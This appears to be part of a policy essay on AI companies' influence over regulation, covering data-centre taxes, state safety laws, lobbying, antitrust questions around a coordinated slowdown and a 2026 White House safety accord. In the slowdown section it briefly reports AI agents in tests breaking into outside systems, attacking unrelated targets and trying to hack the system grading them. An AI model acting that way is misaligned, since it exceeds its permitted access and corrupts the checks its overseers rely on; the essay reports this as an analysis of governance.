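An AI company's home government may have more power than either the company or its customers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreigner. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

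### Loudoun County

Loudoun County, Virginia, near Washington, has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that data centres supplied 31% of the county's revenue. The county has put the data centres' share of its general fund at nearly 40%, which is close to the levels found in oil states.

Loudoun County's property tax rate fell from about $1.20 per $100 of value in 2013 to about 80 cents in 2025, which saves the owner of a $700,000 house $2,800 a year. Residents still complained about noise, power lines and the loss of land for other uses, although under rentier-state theory people who pay less tax should demand less from their government.

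For years, owners of land in certain zones could build data centres without approval from the county's elected supervisors if they followed the zoning rules. In March 2025 the supervisors ended that right, and each new project now needs public hearings and a vote. Dependence on the industry did not stop the county from restricting it, probably because voters choose the supervisors and the existing data centres could not leave. The new limits also made it harder for newcomers to build, so they may have made the existing sites more valuable, a side effect that Stigler would have recognised.

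Although a data centre can't move, the chips inside it can, and they wear out or become outdated within a few years. This affects the county because much of its revenue comes from a tax on computer equipment, not on buildings. The county has taxed new equipment on 50% of its purchase price in the first year, 40% in the second and so on down to 10%. At a tax rate of about 4%, $100 million of new servers would bring in about $2 million in the first year but only about $400,000 in the fifth. To maintain its income, the county needs the owner to keep buying servers.

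Vernon's obsolescing bargain therefore applies only in part. The company can't threaten to move its building, but every few years it can put its newest chips elsewhere. This can put pressure on a county even if the company doesn't intend a threat. In 2021, Loudoun received about $60 million less from data-centre equipment than it had budgeted for. A county could protect itself as Norway does, by saving part of the money and limiting how much of it goes on everyday services.

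### Washington's share of Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia needs a licence from the US government to sell advanced chips to China. In August 2025 it agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with American export limits. The deal raised little money, partly because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

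The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Under terms set in January 2026, the government charges the 25% as a tariff when the chips, most of which come from Taiwan, enter the United States for testing on their way to China.

The money is far too little to make the US government dependent on Nvidia. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of these chips to China, the government would receive $2.5 billion, or about 0.05% of federal revenue. Nvidia depends much more on the government, which can refuse a licence for chips Nvidia has not yet shipped. But the government can't easily get chips back once they are in China.

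The arrangement resembles the Minerals Management Service more than an oil state. Officials are supposed to decide whether a sale would endanger national security, but the government they work for now earns money only if they approve it. On a $1 billion order, a refusal would cost the Treasury $250 million.

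## The campaigns over state and federal AI laws, 2024–2026

The US government controls where Nvidia can sell its chips but has left most safety rules for AI models to the states. California and New York wrote the first broad safety laws for frontier developers. Both states published their drafts, so anyone can see which duties were removed and, in some cases, who objected to them.

### Four versions of a safety law

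California's legislature passed the first of these bills, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required a developer to write a safety plan, undergo a yearly independent audit and be able to shut its model down. It would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

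The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called these requirements "not onerous", partly because developers claimed they already did similar risk assessments. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported it. Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

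Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower bill, SB 53. New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten version in March 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
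|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Second test | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million, for the main duties | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million, for the main duties |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
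| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of the training run's compute cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of that cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |
| Duties on data-centre operators | Identify large customers | None | None | None |

SB 1047's percentage penalties would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs around $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $14 million, and more for a bigger run. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, an amount Anthropic was taking in every eight minutes in July 2026.

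Both enacted laws still require large developers to publish and follow safety plans. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. SB 53 also protects employees who report certain dangers.

### Who asked for the changes

The California committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists changes legislators made to the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they caused actual harm, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors.

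Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. Three more, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. That association's members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Anthropic supported the bill. The committee does not say which group wanted each change. Companies that lobby through a trade association can avoid opposing a safety law under their own names.

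OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as complying with its rules if they had signed up to European rules or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 grants a small part of what OpenAI wanted, since it lets a state agency accept federal standards for incident reporting if they are at least as strict as California's.

In New York, Hochul proposed replacing the whole RAISE Act with text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators restored the 72-hour deadline and secured a new state office to oversee developers, along with a wording change that requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle risks. But they lost the ban on unsafe releases and the test based on the cost of compute. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill in the state senate, accused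 technology and venture capital firms of trying "to literally write their own AI safety laws for us".

Hochul gave a different reason. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her as complaining that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Whatever her motive, New York started from the concessions that companies had won in California, so the companies did not have to negotiate them again.

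New York's legislators had also dropped annual audits and whistleblower protections before the bill reached the governor. Both were in an earlier Senate version but not in the one that passed in June.

### A threshold measured in compute

All four texts define a frontier model by the compute used to train it, and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations has not changed since 2024. Developers have since learned to do much more with the same compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then a year after Newsom signed SB 53, a model as capable as one that had needed 10²⁶ operations would have needed only about 1.7 × 10²⁵. Kaplan's statement that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations suggests that this is already a problem. A company that has trained one model above the threshold still counts as a frontier developer, but it doesn't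 have to publish the report required for frontier models when it releases a model below the threshold.

SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the threshold every year. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power in response to the bill's opponents. A state department can now only recommend that the legislature make changes. This concession may matter more than the lower penalties, though it attracted less attention.

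The second test also changed who has to comply. The RAISE Act as passed would have fully covered a start-up that spends $200 million training a model and has no customers yet. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which replaced that text, requires such a start-up to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but doesn't require a safety plan. City & State points out that the original test would also have covered Chinese developers with little revenue.

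A regulator can look up a company's revenue more easily than its use of compute, so a state official would probably have to ask the company which of its models exceed the threshold.

SB 1047 would also have made data centre operators a source of information for California. It covered data centres capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or very roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. When a customer rented enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to check the customer's identity, assess whether the customer planned to train one, and keep records for the attorney general for seven years. The operator would also have needed a way to shut the customer's model down. None of the three later texts imposes these duties, so owners of compute have no obligations under these laws unless they also develop models.

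### The attempt to override the states

A company that sells its models throughout the country has to meet the strictest state's rules. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but the extra time is of little use to a developer that must report the same incident to New York within 72 hours. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). A developer that avoided audits in California and New York will probably face them anyway. Federal preemption is therefore much more valuable to a company than a victory in any one state.

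In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. OpenAI had asked the White House that March for relief from state rules, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) said that state efforts might gain momentum as a result.

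President Trump tried another approach in December, issuing an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws the department considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. Trump issued it a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

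An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Congress had passed no general AI safety law that a state law could conflict with, so the order also asked officials to draft one. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that it considered unduly burdensome but let states keep some powers, such as protecting children.

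States kept passing AI laws after the order. Besides the Illinois law, California passed one in September 2026 that lets the state approve independent organisations to evaluate AI systems, though developers don't have to use them. The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Companies can reasonably argue for one national rule because complying with 50 different laws is expensive. Preemption would not weaken oversight if Congress replaced the state laws with equally strict federal ones, but the 2025 moratorium would have removed the state rules without replacing them. SB 53 has its own small preemption clause, added for the bill's opponents, which stops cities and counties from regulating the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

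### Lobbyists and campaign groups

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the three companies' total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

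*OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. These figures add up to $4.4 million, but POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million, perhaps because POGO also counts payments to outside lobbying firms. Meta spent $5.99 million, 15% less than in the first quarter. Its total for the first nine months of 2026 therefore comes to about $19 million, roughly as much as POGO reports for the other three companies combined. Only part of that money concerns AI, because Meta also lobbies about social media.

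These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic's compute cost about $4.5 million an hour in the third quarter, so the three companies' lobbying for the whole quarter cost less than two hours of Anthropic's compute. The figures exclude lobbying in state capitals, where legislators made most of the changes described above.

Campaign groups had far more money. Leading the Future, a group that favours light national rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had set up separate groups for state elections and planned to spend $65 million. That month Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

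Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for safer AI, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. This was an exaggeration, since Anthropic donated to the other side, but the groups opposed to state regulation did start with several times as much money.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York State Assembly, entered the 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. In November 2025 Leading the Future named him as its first target and promised to spend millions of dollars against him. In its advertisements, it attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts from the immigration authorities, and said little about AI safety. A group connected to Public First Action spent about $450,000 supporting him.

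The advertisements' connection to AI regulation was easy for voters to miss but clear to other legislators. If a group spends $2.5 million against one candidate and 100 legislators elsewhere take notice, it has paid $25,000 to warn each of them. Carpenter and Moss list fear of political retaliation as one way an industry can influence officials who have taken nothing from it. The attacks could also backfire, and Bores used them in his own fundraising.

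Leading the Future announced its campaign while Hochul was deciding what to do with Bores's bill, so the prospect of such spending may have influenced her. The spending's effect on voters could not have, because she signed the bill six months before the primary. But her proposal closely followed an existing California law, and she might have made it without any threat.

### The November midterms

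Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. From January, they will chair the committees and can use subpoenas to question AI companies. In the 1930s, subpoenas revealed who had paid for the fake telegrams against the utilities bill. Shortly before the election, POGO reported criticism of AI from across the political spectrum, including fears of job losses, rising electricity prices and harm to learning. Members of the outgoing Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI, and one non-profit group classed about half of them as attempts to reduce AI's harms. Any new federal law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

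A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if that slowed development. Stigler's theory therefore describes AI in 2026 poorly, because it assumes that most voters lose too little from the rules an industry wants to notice them. Peltzman's regulator, who needs support from both the public and the industry, would respond to such widespread public concern. But voters have strong opinions about AI in general and are much less likely to follow an argument about whether a threshold should depend on revenue or compute.

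### What interviews and news reports can add

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to map the industry's influence, based on interviews with 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that companies would cause AI rules to be weak, missing or aimed at the wrong goals. That concern fits what later happened to the state bills better than a fear of excessive licensing does.

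Interviews are good for finding channels of influence that leave no public record, because people who work in policy can describe private meetings or explain why a proposal never reached a vote. But interviews can't measure how often each channel works. More experts mentioned agenda-setting (15) than advocacy (13), but that doesn't mean agenda-setting has more effect. People in the same small field may also have learned their views from one another.

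Later researchers used public material. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 for ideas about technology and the public interest that came from industry. This method can identify assumptions that senators and witnesses shared, but a senator may share a company's view without having got it from the company. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues classified the methods of influence that appeared in news coverage. News reports are easier to check than anonymous interviews, but they will miss whatever journalists did not discover.

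### Did companies weaken the rules?

The removal of audits from SB 53 is the best candidate for capture in California. Newsom's advisers had stressed independent evaluation, and the Assembly committee had approved an earlier version of the bill by 10 votes to 0. The public also has a fairly clear interest in having someone other than the developer check its claims. Legislators then removed the audits, and an official document attributes the change to the bill's opponents. Few of the historical cases offer such direct written evidence linking an industry's objections to a weaker law.

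The link still falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard. The committee does not identify who asked for the change or what they said. Legislators may have feared another veto from a governor who wanted light rules for his own reasons. Also, few firms knew how to audit a frontier developer, which is why the earlier version gave them until 2030. If this was corrosive capture, it was the weak kind, because Californians are better off with SB 53 than with no law.

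In New York, Hochul's proposal nearly copied California's law, which companies had already helped to weaken, but matching that law also serves the legitimate aim of making compliance simpler. The removal of the ban on unsafe releases is the hardest change to explain this way, because a company could obey the ban in New York without breaking any Californian rule. Defenders of the removal could reply that nobody had defined an "unreasonable" risk precisely enough for a developer to know when it was breaking the law.

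### Did some companies want to burden their rivals?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its donation to Public First Action were deliberate political acts, so the accusation meets part of the test.

SB 53 fits the accusation poorly. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which include Anthropic and exclude nearly every start-up. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also states that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. Requiring them to continue adds little to their work and may force a less careful competitor to publish plans too. That could benefit both Anthropic and the public.

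A fixed cost could still favour the largest companies among those covered. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 1% of its revenue on it, while one with revenue of $65 billion would spend less than 0.01%. The accusation of regulatory capture would be more convincing if a developer lobbied to lower the revenue threshold or to add a licence that only the largest companies could afford. In California, the threshold instead rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the audits that would have cost the most were dropped.

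### Did owning compute make a difference?

Whether companies owned or rented their compute did not determine their positions on these laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both rented almost all their compute from cloud companies, yet they disagreed about SB 1047 and the federal moratorium. Among the owners, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Musk supported it.

Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google, but it supported SB 53 even though a trade association to which both companies belong opposed the bill unless it was amended. A cloud company might put more pressure on a customer over a rule that directly affected data centres. SB 1047 contained such a rule, but the later bills did not cover data-centre operators, so they were not a test of this possibility. The omission suited every owner of compute, although the published record does not show that any of them asked for it.

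## The 2026 antitrust exemption request and the White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about California's first AI safety bill, but in September 2026 the heads of both companies said that AI development should slow down. Agreeing to slow down together was legally risky, because American antitrust law forbids most agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government's permission, but the Trump administration did not give it. Instead, six AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House at the end of the month.

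### The calls for a slowdown

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The incident that most alarmed Amodei involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was minimal, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

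Other people had already called for coordination. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted OpenAI researchers who had signed a petition to pace AI development. On 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state safety laws issued a statement asking developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

OpenAI first asked for mandatory rules. On 10 September, Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) that the company wanted Congress to require testing, independent assessment, incident reporting, and evaluations that a model must pass before release.

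Amodei published his essay two days later. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that some coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he wanted a narrow waiver for safety discussions between rivals. Governments would only have to allow the discussions, not join them.

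Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right." But OpenAI viewed the legal problem differently and wanted Congress to clarify whether a joint slowdown could break antitrust law, as Abdullahi reported in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (2026). Altman also said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that a day later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

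Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not want to take part in what Hoffman called an "AI OPEC" in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (2026). The name refers to the group of oil-exporting countries that limits its members' production. Hoffman also doubted that technology executives could stop competing for long.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are in this group because competitors that restrict supply can usually raise prices.

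Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year improving their models. If both cut this to $6 billion, each saves $4 billion and neither loses customers to the other. If only one cuts, it saves $4 billion but loses $7 billion of business to its rival. Neither will slow down alone, but together they can save $8 billion a year while their customers get worse models for the same price. These figures are the same whether the companies want more profit or more time for safety research.

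A company that slows down on its own does not break section 1, which applies only to agreements. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the legal risk grows as companies bind themselves more tightly. He discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem.

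Developers face little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to pause, but a court could treat a contract between them as an illegal limit on output. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Felstead points out that the commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause work also give a plaintiff proof that an agreement exists.

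A safety motive might not help in court. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient in AI cases, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had no part in the deal. A company would still have to risk years of litigation to find out.

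The potential damages are large because successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, they would lose $240 million, and the companies could owe them $720 million. In an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may also deter companies from useful work such as joint safety testing.

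### What an exemption would add

The effect of an exemption would depend on its wording. If it covered only discussions, engineers at two companies could compare test results without worrying that someone would later use the meeting as evidence of a conspiracy, but the companies still couldn't agree to delay their next models by six months. Amodei's plan included limits on the pace of progress, so the companies would eventually need an exemption that covered such agreements too. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than the narrow waiver Constantin describes.

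Companies can already do some of this work legally, and Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. They can write technical standards through an independent body. They can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan, or ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion. Customers could still sue a company that had received either one.

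The two agencies could also publish general guidance. In March 2026 Felstead proposed in Lawfare that they promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies later opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a group of antitrust experts. Almost none of them wanted Congress to write a special exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would be enough. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that reduce competition.

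Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution. If Congress ordered every developer to stop when its models reached a certain level of capability, the developers would be obeying the law, not conspiring. The compulsory evaluations that OpenAI requested could work similarly, since they would delay failing models without an agreement between rivals. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests starting with domestic regulation. It argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on.

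Earlier in 2026, some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The exemption had not become law by mid-September, and Congress was still considering the bill in early December.

### The government and some customers object

On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulation would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let existing companies stop competing with one another. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. By October, however, the administration was calling the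 request "moat-digging", slang for building barriers against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google on 18 September. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, a proposed class action in California federal court, they allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged harm to paying subscribers.

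Stan reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They cite Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The companies could argue that each made its own decision. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators did not limit anyone's output, and a company may lawfully copy a competitor's idea. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more because it suggests private cooperation, but the plaintiffs would need to show what the companies discussed. Whatever the court decides, the case gives other companies a reason to keep quiet about whether their safety plans are legal.

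### Safety and self-interest

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the AI race when he asked everyone to slow down and already followed many of the testing practices he wanted the government to impose on others. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, which would make Anthropic both the Baptist and the bootlegger in Yandle's terms. Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

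The safety argument starts from how quickly AI is improving. Felstead cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. If developers halved the pace, the yearly increase would be slightly less than threefold, and researchers would have more time to study each generation of models before the next. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that researchers now need to understand.

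One careful company can't achieve this alone, because a less careful one would take the lead. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, and none did. Some of the people asking for coordination in 2026, including the state legislators, also had little to gain from a cartel. The OpenAI researchers who signed the petition were asking their own employer to slow down.

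Ferguson's suspicion has a sound basis in history. The oil refiners' agreements of the early 1870s failed partly because new refiners kept entering the business, so a cartel of AI developers would want rules that kept newcomers out. But a slowdown for safety would also fail if a careless newcomer could ignore it. A request for both regulation and an exemption could therefore come from either motive.

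Who would control the slowdown is a better test of sincerity. In June, Amodei had argued that the government should have legal power to block dangerous AI releases, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. The government could use that power against Anthropic, and most cartels would not want to give an official that much control. This is some evidence of sincerity, though Texas oil producers accepted state limits on their output partly because the limits kept prices high.

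Karpf would rather have the government hold AI companies responsible for harm, citing an argument by the former FTC chair Lina Khan. This approach would not require any agreement between rivals. It would work well for ordinary accidents but less well for the catastrophe Amodei fears, because no company could pay for the damage.

### Four layers of self-policing

President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI, and the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

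The text takes up one page, with a second page for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and release frontier models:

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff running internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent unintended hacking |
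| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure the company fixes problems |

If a model broke into another company's computers during a test, for example, the first team should notice and stop it. The second should ask why the controls didn't prevent it, and the outside auditor should check whether the repair worked. If managers did nothing, the auditor could report this to the board committee. But the accord gives no one outside the company the power to make the board act. The auditor would also need to be independent enough to deliver bad news, which depends partly on who pays the auditor.

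The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. California could already enforce some of them indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow their published safety plans. If a developer included the outside audits in its plan and then skipped them, the state could penalize it.

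The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. These meetings gave them a forum for some of the discussions Amodei wanted, but a president's approval does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In *Socony-Vacuum*, the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies for a scheme that officials had encouraged. The six companies can probably discuss how to test a model safely, but agreeing on when to release one would be much riskier legally.

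There was reason to doubt self-policing even on the day of the signing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one in the accord's second layer would do little good if executives could ignore it in the same way. The board committee is meant to prevent this, but it can do so only if someone tells it about the warnings.

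### Did the companies get what they wanted?

The companies did not get their exemption, and the White House accord imposed no new legal duties on them. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the lack of new duties would be evidence of capture only if the industry had sought it and helped to bring it about. The public record suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic did not seek it, since both had asked for compulsory rules that summer.

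Trump would probably have chosen self-policing even if no company had lobbied for it. He had tried to override state AI laws in 2025 and had resisted calls for new safety rules. On the day of the signing, he promised not to "stifle" AI. David Sacks, who had advised him on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start".

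However, the public requests may not show everything the companies wanted. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, had also given his own money to Leading the Future, which supported politicians less likely to pass the strict rules OpenAI said it wanted. A company also risks little by asking for strict regulation if it expects the president to refuse. It would take internal documents or testimony to show whether any of the six had privately encouraged the administration to keep the accord voluntary.

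The administration's conflicts with Anthropic do not easily fit a simple story of capture. In June the Commerce Department's licensing order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reported that in August Sacks accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. By September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to avoid another fight. It may therefore have signed a weak accord because of the government's power over it.

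A government can have power over one company without regulating the industry effectively. In September officials chose not to create a regular process for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. An administration that relies on occasional orders can punish a company it dislikes while leaving its competitors alone, which gives every company a reason to seek the president's favour.

As with the state laws, owning compute doesn't explain the companies' positions. Musk's company and Meta both own data centres, but Musk supported a slowdown and Zuckerberg opposed one. The other three hyperscalers, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, did not sign the accord. Nvidia, which earns its money from developers' demand for chips, did sign, but the accord did not ask anyone to train fewer or smaller models.

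By early December Amodei doubted that an international agreement to stop AI development could last. He preferred national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation (training one model on another's output), according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*. National regulation would need support from the new Congress. The signatories' response to such regulation will be better evidence of their intentions than the accord. If AI companies use the accord to argue against compulsory rules in 2027, as BP used voluntary programmes in 2009, the case that this is corrosive capture will be much stronger.

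## Government AI testers who depend on the companies they test

The White House accord relies on companies' own staff and on outside auditors to find dangerous faults in AI models. The United States and Britain also each have a small public body that tests powerful models, often before release, but neither can force a company to hand one over.

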